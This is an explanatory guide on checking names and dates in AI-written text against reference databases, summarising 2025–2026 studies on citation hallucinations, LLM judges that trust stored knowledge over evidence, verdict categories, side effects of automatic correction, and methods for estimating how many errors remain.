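Results on news are harder to interpret. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, the BBC and other public broadcasters found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers based on news articles. Tech Brew (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of answers from Gemini and between 30% and 37% of answers from Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. But many of these problems were missing or wrong attributions rather than false facts, and all four products have changed since.

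In a more recent test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they did this better than search engines, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The falsehoods were well known, and other people had already debunked them. But when Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks, it received misinformation both times.

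A wrong birth year in an obscure biography is less likely to have been corrected anywhere, so a model searching the web has only ordinary pages to rely on. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence as the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. Such a database has to cover many subjects and stay up to date, which is difficult for political claims but much easier for paper authorship and prize dates.

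## Checking names and dates against a reference database

A reference database stores facts in separate fields, such as a paper's authors or the date of an award, so a checker can compare a name or date with the value in one field instead of searching for it in prose. Two examples are Crossref, a registry of scholarly works whose entries come from publishers, and Wikidata, a general database of people, places, works and events that anyone can edit.

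### Looking up a name and a date

A look-up takes five steps:

1. Choose a database with authority for the fact, preferably one that gets its entries from whoever was in a position to know.
2. Search for candidate records.
3. Settle which record is the right one, using details other than the name or date in doubt.
4. Fetch the field that corresponds to the claim.
5. Normalise both values and compare them.

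Crossref is a good choice for checking "Maurice Wilkins" in the DNA example because the claim is about who wrote a paper. The paper's title contains neither "DNA" nor "double helix", so the checker may have to find the title first. The checker could also open the record for Wilkins's own paper by accident, since that paper starts on the page where Watson and Crick's ends and the two papers' identifiers differ by one digit. That record lists Wilkins as an author. The correct record lists J. D. Watson and F. H. C. Crick, so Wilkins is wrong.

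To check the year of James Watson's Nobel Prize, the checker can open his Wikidata record and confirm that it describes the molecular biologist born in 1928, not a namesake. The record lists his many awards with their dates. It gives 1962 for the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, so a text that gives 1963 is wrong. The Nobel organisation's own list is more authoritative, but Wikidata is easier for a program to query and covers many other awards.

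### Existence, property and support

A look-up can answer three different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An existence check looks up whether a person, paper or court case exists. It catches inventions, such as the supposed EFF experts, but misses errors that replace the correct name or date with another real one, such as Wilkins or 1963.

A property check tests whether the entity has the property that the text gives it, in this case whether Wilkins co-wrote the double-helix paper. This catches the error if the property is stated exactly, as a web search question should be.

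In a support check, the checker determines whether the record supports the whole sentence. With both errors corrected, the DNA example still states that Watson and Crick received the prize for the double-helix model. The names and the year don't confirm the reason for the prize, so the checker has to read the prize citation, which is for discoveries about the molecular structure of nucleic acids.

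Date errors in *FactNet* include a date of death given as a date of birth. Both dates are in the same Wikidata record, so a program that only checked whether the date appeared somewhere in the record would miss the error. To catch it, the program has to compare the date with the date-of-birth field.

### How FactNet links facts to text

*FactNet*, from February 2026, connects 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. For each statement, a program searches the subject's Wikipedia page for the value, which may appear as a link to the right entity, a matching field in the page's information box or a table, or a matching date, number or phrase in a sentence. The program records the exact position of each match so that anyone can find the passage.

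The program also merges statements that express the same fact, but by default only if they are identical after normalisation. A list of rules allows a few looser matches, such as ignoring the day in a date or converting units, and the program records the reason for each. In an audit, 0.5% of the strict merges and 1.7% of the looser ones were wrong. A checker can be equally cautious, since a record that gives only "1953" is compatible with "25 April 1953" but doesn't confirm the day.

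Human auditors checked 4,200 of the links to text and judged about 92% correct. The program also missed roughly a quarter of the facts on the page. It missed dates and periods most often, in 38% of cases in one sample, mainly because the article expressed them in different words. If a program can't find a date, that is therefore weak evidence that the date is wrong.

The researchers then turned 2,000 of the facts into questions and asked two models to answer them from stored knowledge. These are the error rates for GPT-4o in English:

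| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations between people or organisations | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

GPT-4o's overall error rate was 22.4% in English and 44.1% in the languages with the fewest resources. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions. Current models make fewer errors, but the order is useful to someone who has time for only some look-ups. Databases such as Crossref and Wikidata store dates and relations in separate fields.

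### Scholarly references

A reference to a paper suits automatic checking because it already consists of fields. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, describes a free tool that searches Crossref first and takes up to three candidates. If it finds no good match, or the details disagree, it also searches two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and scores how similar two strings are:

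> similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

The formula counts edits in the same way as the character error rate. For authors, the tool instead calculates the share of family names in the record that also appear in the reference. If the title matches well but the authors don't, then on a scale from 0 to 100

> confidence = title similarity − 0.5 × (100 − author similarity)

Suppose a reference gives the double-helix paper's exact title but lists its authors as Watson and Wilkins. One of the two real authors appears, so author similarity is 50 and confidence is 100 − 25 = 75. The tool counts a reference as existing if its best match scores above 50, so this one passes. It then deducts up to 40 points for the mismatch and for "Wilkins", a name that isn't in the record. A user who checks only whether the paper exists, without reading the warnings, will miss the error.

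A wrong year is easier to miss. When the other fields match, the score is the average of the similarities for title, authors, journal and year. If the tool compares years with the same formula, 1954 is 75% similar to 1953, and the average is still about 94. Abbonato lists penalties for wrong titles, authors and journals but none for a wrong year, so years need an exact comparison.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this tool and four others on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, authors and identifiers, and works they could not find.

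| Tool | Problems found, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the correct references. HalRef flagged correct references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags were no better than guesses in this test. Nearly a third of the references had problems, far more than in most papers. In a list of 100 references with two errors, RefChecker would probably find both but also flag about 50 correct references. The sample is small, and the results don't distinguish invented papers from real ones with a wrong author or year.

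Language models that check references can mistake real ones for fakes. The Decoder reports that in tests of a tool called CiteAudit, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detected many fake citations but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

Many false alarms come from the way programs read a reference list. *The 17% Gap* (İlter 2026, since revised as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*) checked 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and reported that 939, or 17%, were "phantoms" that matched no record. But by İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of the phantoms were real papers whose details a program had garbled when extracting text from a PDF. Another 16.4% had an identifier that led nowhere, sometimes because the extraction had cut it short. Only 48 citations, fewer than 1% of those checked, resembled nothing in the databases, and some of those may be real works that the databases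 don't cover. Pasting references in as text, or exporting them from a reference manager, avoids the extraction problem.

Correct references can also differ from the database. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found that many suspicious references were valid variants, human errors or mismatches in the publisher's own data, such as a different form of the name Chesñevar. Human errors are common, and Abbonato cites older studies in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy. A mismatch is worth correcting, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the reference.

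### What large audits leave out

The largest audits of references count invented references but leave out most real ones with wrong details. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit in The Lancet that found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references. According to Badalova and Mayr, one paper in 2,828 contained a fake reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026. The Lancet's researchers counted a reference only if its identifier led to a different work and they could not find its title in the main databases, so a real title with the wrong author would not count.

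Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, also searched by title. They checked 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 in four large archives contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. To allow for real works missing from the databases, they subtracted the share of titles that had gone unmatched before language models came into wide use. Their rate for biomedical papers, 0.27% of references, is far higher than The Lancet's, probably in part because The Lancet's audit covered only references with an identifier.

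Checking only titles against a database misses the errors that are hardest to notice. Of 30 references that *Testing Our Foundations* classified as hallucinated, 17 combined a real title with wrong authors, a wrong venue or a wrong year, so a title search would find a match for all 17.

Comparing a citation's other fields helps, but close imitations of real papers can still pass. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla and Lee (2026) tested a tool that compares title, authors and venue with the nearest papers in Semantic Scholar. It flagged the great majority of a set of confirmed fake citations from a 2025 AI conference. The few it missed each closely resembled a single real paper.

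### Court citations

An American court citation such as "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" also consists of fields. It gives the case name, the volume, series and first page of the decision, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. A checker can look up "997 F.2d 762" and compare the name, court and year in the record with those in the citation.

Each part of a citation can be real while the combination is wrong. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at that location is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give this example in *Who Checks the Citations?*, for which they had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its location. About 25% of the early models' citations were hallucinated,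 compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

Liu and colleagues then planted errors in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and had models search for them. The models could use the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. GPT-5 and Gemini ran in a program the researchers had built, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

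| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations found | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Wrong case names found | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Altered quotations found | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong pages found | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Precision of all flags | 41% | 76% | 17% |

A holding is what the court decided. The models did best when a look-up was enough and worse when they had to read the opinion. But the results in the first two rows probably overstate how well the models would do on real errors. The invented citations used series of law reports that don't exist, and the wrong names came from other real cases chosen at random. A model that confuses two cases is more likely to give the name of a related one.

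The test has no separate category for a wrong court or year. A record normally contains both, so a program should be able to compare them as easily as the name, but one that checks only the case name would miss a wrong year.

Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up didn't find, mostly because they used the numbering of a commercial database such as Westlaw. Gemini flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 33 and Claude 14. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources, including one unpublished decision, Walters v. Benedict College, which it found cited in a document from another federal court. Claude often searched for the opinion itself, which could confirm that the case existed but not that its number was correct.

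Better access would remove some of these errors. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain the poor results on wrong pages. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of cases since 2001.

### A real case that doesn't support the sentence

Even when given the right text, a model can accept a citation that doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that correctly cited Zubulake v. UBS Warburg but attributed to it a quotation that isn't in the opinion. Checking that the case exists wouldn't catch this error, and neither would comparing every field in the citation.

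Verma tested models on about 2,000 real citations from court opinions. He replaced some with an unrelated case, replaced some with another case cited nearby in the same document, and changed only the page number in others. The models received the text of the cited case, or just the cited page if the citation gave one, and had to decide whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

| Model | Unrelated case found | Nearby case found | Wrong page found | Correct citations flagged |
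|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

The closer the replacement was to the original, the more often the models accepted it, as people do when Moses replaces Noah in a question about the ark. The models missed wrong pages because those pages dealt with the same topic. Telling them to check that the cited page itself supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms. Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with the labels for the court opinions 88% of the time on average.

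It is safer to check a name or date against the relevant field in a record than to ask a model whether the record fits. A model given Wilkins's paper and the sentence about the double helix may well report a match, because both are about the structure of DNA. Checking the name against the author field makes that mistake much less likely.

### Models that look facts up while writing

A model could avoid some wrong names by consulting a database before it writes a name. In *CO-LMLM* (July 2026), Feldman, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to do this. They marked the factual spans in the training text and did not train the models to predict the words in those spans, so that the models would learn to look facts up instead of storing them.

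Some language models write a special marker where a fact belongs. A program takes the model's vector at that marker, finds the database entry with the most similar vector, and inserts the entry's text, usually a few words such as a name or year. The model then continues from there. The standard database for this method contains about 240 million snippets that a program extracted from Wikipedia. Each snippet is linked to its source document, so a reader can see where a name came from, but nobody has curated the entries.

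The largest model, with 360 million parameters, got 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified right, compared with 1.3% for a model of the same size trained on the same text without a database. Its score fell to 0.5% with look-ups switched off. Gemini 3 Pro scores far higher from stored knowledge, but it is a vastly larger model.

Feldman and colleagues examined the model's answers to 100 questions about less well-known subjects, of which 45 were wrong:

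- **Wrong retrieval (32 errors).** The model looked something up at the right point, but no snippet it received contained the answer. Asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer and a photography magazine.
- **Missing or misdirected look-up (12 errors).** The model never asked for the fact in question. Asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, genre and director.
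- **Misuse of a correct result (1 error).** The model retrieved the answer but didn't state it.

Most of the errors happened in the second and third steps of a look-up, when the model was finding the record. Once it had the right fact, it almost always used it. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Both men wrote a book with that title, as did at least three other authors, so the database entry was correct but for a different book. A person checking the name would need the book's year or subject to identify the right author.

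Some of the 32 failures may have been unavoidable, because the researchers could not always confirm that the database contained the answer. Across all 1,399 questions, making the model look something up before every answer corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong.

### Missing, wrong and outdated records

No database covers everything, and obscure people, whose details most need checking, are the least likely to have a record. Crossref has records for more than 140 million works, but Abbonato notes that it may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. In *FactNet*, five languages supply 63% of the links to text, and 77% of the people whose sex is recorded are men. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a name is wrong, especially if the person belongs to a group that the database covers poorly.

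Records can also be wrong. About 28% of the Wikidata statements in *FactNet* have no reference attached. When a statement has one, the checker can open it and confirm the value. Agreement between Wikidata and the information box on a Wikipedia page may not be independent confirmation, because some boxes take their contents from Wikidata.

A database can also be out of date. *FactNet* uses copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from 1 November 2025, so it gives no date of death for James Watson, who died on 6 November 2025. When the researchers used *FactNet* to supply evidence to a question-answering system, 31% of the remaining errors were on questions where the copy was out of date, and 27% were on rare entities for which it had no evidence. The checker should note when the database was last updated, particularly when checking deaths and current jobs.

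### Two correct forms of one date or name

A date can differ from the one in the database and still be right. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the Julian calendar, which England then used, and on 4 January 1643 in the Gregorian calendar. Wikidata stores the calendar with each date, so a program can convert dates to the same calendar before comparing them. A paper can also have two correct years if it appeared online in December and in print in January, or as a preprint in an earlier year than the journal version.

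Names from other alphabets cause more trouble because they can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. For example, the Russian mathematician Chebyshev's name can be spelled "Tschebyscheff" in German. By CheckIfExist's formula, those two spellings are 62% similar, while "Watson" and "Wilson", the name of one of Wilkins's co-authors, are 67% similar. Any threshold low enough to match the two spellings of Chebyshev would also match Watson with Wilson.

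A list of known name variants works better than a similarity score. Wikidata stores alternative names in each person's record, and many library catalogues do the same. The checker can look for the text's spelling among the variants, then confirm the match with a birth year or a work, since two people can share a spelling. Identifiers avoid this problem when both the text and the database have them. Few texts give identifiers for people, but many reference lists give one for each paper. The checker still has to compare the authors and year in the record with those in the text, because an identifier can be wrong by a single digit.

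## Deciding the verdict, correcting the text and estimating what was missed

After finding a source document, web page or database record, a checker still has to compare it with the text, decide what to do about each name or date, and estimate how many errors are left. Many automatic checks use a language model for the comparison, and the model may rely on its stored knowledge instead of the evidence.

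### When stored knowledge overrides the evidence

Researchers often have a language model grade answers against a reference answer, which the instructions define as correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave such judges false references. They replaced the reference answer to each of about 3,450 questions from four collections with a wrong one of the same type. For each question they prepared two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. A judge that follows the reference should accept the answer that matches it and reject the other, even when the reference is false.

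A random swap replaced the reference answer with another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, in a question about the best goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer suggested by GPT-5, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

The thirteen judges were three OpenAI models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. The table shows how often five of them gave the right verdict on science questions.

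| Judge | Original reference | After a random swap | Original reference | After a plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The two columns for the original reference differ because the wrong candidate answers differ. With random swaps, GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Science questions produced the largest drops, probably because models have stored those facts most firmly. On a set of mostly "who" questions, GPT-4o fell from 98.0% to 70.9%. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

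The judges could do the task. When the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the drop nearly disappeared. The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference still left a drop of 34.1 percentage points on randomly swapped science questions, down from 48.7.

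Real documents rarely contain swaps as absurd as the random ones, so the plausible swaps are a better guide to ordinary checking. But small differences aren't always safer. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), models had to report values they received from a tool. Subtle changes to a value led them to fall back on stored knowledge in four of five subject areas, while extreme changes did so in only one. The tasks are different, and neither result predicts which discrepancies a particular model will overlook.

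Stored knowledge also interferes when the evidence is true and the model is wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, and then with it. When a model had given the same wrong verdict every time, accurate evidence corrected it in only 25% to 44% of cases. When it had been right every time, falsified evidence misled it in 28% to 70% of cases. Several of these models are small or old, but the result suggests that showing a checking model the right page may not be enough if it has stored the same wrong name as the model that wrote the text.

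### What reasoning models change

Models trained to reason before answering did much better in Lee and colleagues' test, but the errors that remained were of a different kind. These are the results for randomly swapped science questions:

| Judge | Accepts an answer that matches the false reference | Accepts a true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
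| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A perfect judge would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The ordinary models mostly rejected answers that matched the reference. In a check against a source document, they would wrongly flag correctly copied names. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 rarely did this, but they more often accepted a true answer that the reference contradicted. The smaller one did so three times out of four, so it would pass most of the changes a model makes when it corrects a source without being asked.

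Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is not a substitute. It reduced GPT-4o's drop on plausibly swapped science questions from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but increased its drop on randomly swapped ones from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the explanations in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

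### When to compare strings and dates directly

A program that compares "1963" with "1962" has no stored knowledge to interfere with the result. The difficulty is finding the right passage, and models can help with that. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that conflicts with stored knowledge made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence out of a passage. When models had to answer a question from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge.

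This suggests dividing the work:

1. A model copies out the sentence that states the author or date in question.
2. A program confirms that this sentence appears word for word in the source.
3. The program normalises the name or date in both texts and compares them.

Direct comparison is safer for dates, quantities, page numbers and identifiers, and for names when the checker has a list of accepted spellings. A person or a model still needs to judge paraphrases, translations and questions about who did what.

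*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows how a model can miss a plain numerical difference. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five errors. Two of them gave a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A program that compared numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five.

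Where a model has to give the verdict, a checker can test whether it used the evidence by deleting the passage it cited and asking again. If nothing else in the evidence settles the matter, the verdict should change to undecided. Deng, Cao and colleagues ran this test on claims about Wikipedia articles (*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, 2026). Scored against the original correct verdicts, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its accuracy after the first deletion, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 56%. Some of this was justified, because other sentences sometimes supported the same claim. But after four rounds of deletions the two models still kept 22% and 32%.

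### Four possible verdicts

A check that labels everything either right or wrong hides differences that affect what to do next. These four verdicts are enough for most names and dates:

| Verdict | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence gives the same entity for the same fact | Keep it and record the passage |
| Contradicted | The evidence gives a different entity, and both can't be right | Correct it |
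| Unsupported | The source that should contain the fact doesn't mention it | Remove it from a summary or transcript; elsewhere, find another source or remove it |
| Undecided | The evidence is missing, unclear or conflicting | Search further, state the uncertainty or leave the detail out |

In the DNA example, the byline of the 1953 paper contradicts "Maurice Wilkins". A claim marked "unsupported", however, can still be true. If a model had summarised that paper and added that Watson and Crick won a Nobel Prize in 1962, the addition would be true but unsupported, because the paper appeared nine years before the prize.

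Evidence contradicts a text only if it contains a statement incompatible with that text. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives its checking model this rule with an example. If a text dates an organisation to 1850 and the evidence dates it to 1920, the verdict is "refuted", but if the evidence gives no founding date, the verdict is "insufficient". Without the rule, a model tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which inflates the error count. A different value isn't always a contradiction either, since a page that mentions one university where a scientist worked doesn't contradict a text that mentions another if the scientist could have worked at both.

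Even an explicit verdict of "refuted" needs checking. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled as refuted and found that only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to other sources and not directly contradicted, and 37 followed a different edition. The researchers had run the model's check with four ways of retrieving passages. Claims flagged with all four were genuine errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged with only one.

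A program can also apply the rules. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had models propose quotations for and against a claim. A program confirmed that each quotation was in the evidence, and another model call judged what the quotation established without seeing which side it was meant to support. The program counted the claim as refuted if an accepted quotation contradicted it and none supported it, as supported in the opposite case, and as conflicting if unresolved quotations remained on both sides. It gave no verdict if no quotation was accepted.

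On 300 real claims, a single small model was right 186 times. Using the program's verdict wherever it reached one raised this to 195, but asking the same model five times and taking the majority gave 196. The quotations thus added little accuracy beyond what repetition gave, though they do leave a record that a person can check. A model three times the size was right only 156 times, mainly because it more often declined to decide. The quotations also didn't fully prevent unsupported verdicts. When the researchers left only passages written for other claims, the various methods still decided 7% to 14% of the claims.

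### When sources disagree

Some disagreements disappear once the checker allows for namesakes, different calendars and separate online and print dates. If the conflict is real and the text is a summary or transcript, the checker should follow the source document. For a text about the world, the checker should give the most weight to whichever source was in a position to know the fact.

Counting sources is less reliable. *CoVer* (2026) describes older programs that estimate how trustworthy each source is, and proposes resolving conflicts by consensus among the pieces of evidence. Consensus only helps if the sources are independent and haven't copied one another.

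Models handle conflicting sources badly. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in one setting, conflicting text reduced the accuracy of nine of twelve models by more than 40%. Reasoning models did better in most settings but also lost accuracy. Asking a model to list each value with its source is therefore safer than asking it which one is right.

If the checker can't resolve a conflict between two sources, they can give both versions and attribute them, or use a less precise form that both sources support. "In early 1951" may be enough when two biographies disagree about the day. Replacing one doubtful date with another would make the uncertainty harder to see.

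### Changing the smallest span

A correction should replace the wrong entity and nothing else. In the DNA example, that means changing "Maurice Wilkins" to "Francis Crick" and "1963" to "1962":

> In April 1953 Nature published the double-helix model of DNA by James Watson and Francis Crick. They received a Nobel Prize for it in 1962.

When a model corrects the text, it can also alter names that were right. A program can compare the two versions and show any words that changed besides the intended correction.

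The correction also changes who "they" refers to in the second sentence, from Watson and Wilkins to Watson and Crick. The sentence is still true because all three men shared the prize, but the checker has to confirm this rather than rely on the earlier check of Watson and Wilkins. If the passage continued "The latter worked at King's College London", the correction would introduce an error, since that was true of Wilkins but not of Crick.

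Dates have consequences of the same kind. A sentence stating that the prize came "ten years later" agrees with 1963, but with 1962 it should be nine. After each correction, a checker should therefore look for:

- other mentions of the old name or date, including surnames alone, captions and the index;
- pronouns and phrases such as "the latter" or "his colleague";
- ages, intervals and sequences that depend on a date;
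- explanations that depended on the wrong person, such as a reason for choosing them.

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) suggests that a model often makes later errors even after an early one is corrected. In one experiment, researchers replaced a wrong fact early in a model's answer with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and shorter continuations may explain some of the drop. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a correct fact leads a model to write correct sentences after it.

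### How often automatic correction adds errors

Masimov and colleagues' study gives the most detailed recent figures. Whenever the checking model refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the program checked it again, up to three times. Across 1,920 runs, 49 of the claims that the checker still refuted in the final answers were genuine errors. The rewrites had introduced 17 of these errors (35%).

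Most of the new errors came from false alarms. The researchers grouped repeated flags on the same claim and found 75 groups in which the checker had flagged a correct claim. In 15 of these, the rewrite introduced an error. Of 59 groups with a genuine error, 38 ended fully corrected and 4 ended with a new error. The rewriting model was instructed to fix the problem it was given, whether or not that problem was real.

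Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained one of the 49 errors, but this figure leaves out errors that the checker accepted. From the doctor's review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. A program that stops when its checker finds no more errors may therefore still produce a text that contains some.

Whether automatic correction helps also depends on how many errors there are to begin with. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on difficult questions. Chain-of-verification corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. RARR, which revises answers using retrieved evidence, corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If C is the share of wrong answers corrected and M the share of right answers spoiled, correction does more good than harm only when the error rate is above

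> M / (C + M)

RARR breaks even when about 9% of the answers are wrong, and chain-of-verification when about 16% are. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, RARR fixes about 47 and spoils about 40 correct ones. If only 20 are wrong, it fixes about 9 and spoils about 44. A method that improves a draft with many errors can therefore damage one with few. The model is old and the test used whole answers, so the exact rates won't apply to names and dates in an article, but the same calculation does.

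Newer models also change text that needs no correction. *CLFEC* (2026) measured this in Chinese professional writing. One method using DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.09 edits per 100 characters on text without errors. Running the model as an agent reduced this to 0.39, which is still more than the 0.33 needed to correct texts that did contain factual errors.

Automatic replacement is most defensible when a program has matched the right record and takes the new value directly from a field in that record. For all other corrections, the program should propose changes and a person should approve them one at a time.

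### Planting errors to estimate what remains

A checker can tell little about how many errors remain from the number found unless they also know the recall, which is the share of all errors that the check catches. One way to measure recall is to plant errors in the text before the check and count how many are caught, a method that software testers used in the 1970s.

Suppose an editor plants 20 substitutions in a copy of an article and keeps a list of them. The check finds 15 of the 20, along with 6 real errors. Its recall on the planted errors is 75%, and if it finds real errors at the same rate,

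> real errors ≈ real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found = 6 × 20 / 15 = 8

The text had about 8 real errors, so about 2 remain. The editor then applies the 6 real corrections to the original text, without the planted errors, so that no planted error can be published.

This estimate is rough because it is based on so few errors. If the check finds 15 of 20 planted errors, its true recall could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The 6 real errors it found could then be out of a total of roughly 7 to 12, leaving 1 to 6 still in the text. Planting more errors narrows the range, though chance also affects how many of the real errors the check finds.

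The greater problem is that planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024), which covers the same method for counting people, assumes that planted individuals are indistinguishable from the rest of the population. Planted errors in text often violate this assumption. In the Nikkei study, for example, GPT-5.4 did far worse on real errors than on planted ones. If the check in the example finds real errors only half as often as planted ones, its recall on real errors is 37.5%. The 6 errors it found then imply a total of 16, so 10 remain instead of 2.

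An editor can make the planted errors more realistic by replacing the right person with a colleague or namesake, or the right year with a neighbouring one, and by changing every mention of the name. The best wrong names to plant are ones a model has produced in similar texts, which the editor can find by checking some of those texts completely. The editor should plant the errors before any proofreading, because real errors that have survived one check are harder to catch than average. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate of missed errors as a minimum.

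The test also has to match how the check will be used. In Masimov and colleagues' study, one run found 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the audit confirmed, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. An editor who measures recall with three runs and then checks the next article with a single run will overestimate the share of errors found.

Comparing two independent checks gives an estimate of the missed errors without planting any. If one check finds 8 errors, the other finds 6, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found 10, so an estimated 2 remain. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes this method, called capture-recapture, for two inspectors. It underestimates the total if both checks tend to miss the same errors, because the overlap is then too large. Two language models are therefore a poor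 choice, and a person with a database and a model with web search are probably better.

### Sampling what the check has passed

Another way to estimate the remaining errors is to draw a random sample of the names and dates left in the finished text and look each one up carefully. If the sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. With 95% confidence, the share of wrong entities is no higher than about

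> 3 / n

where n is the number sampled. If all 60 sampled entities are right, up to about 5% of the entities in the text could still be wrong. In a long report with 1,000 entities, that would be as many as 50 errors. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of 300 without an error.

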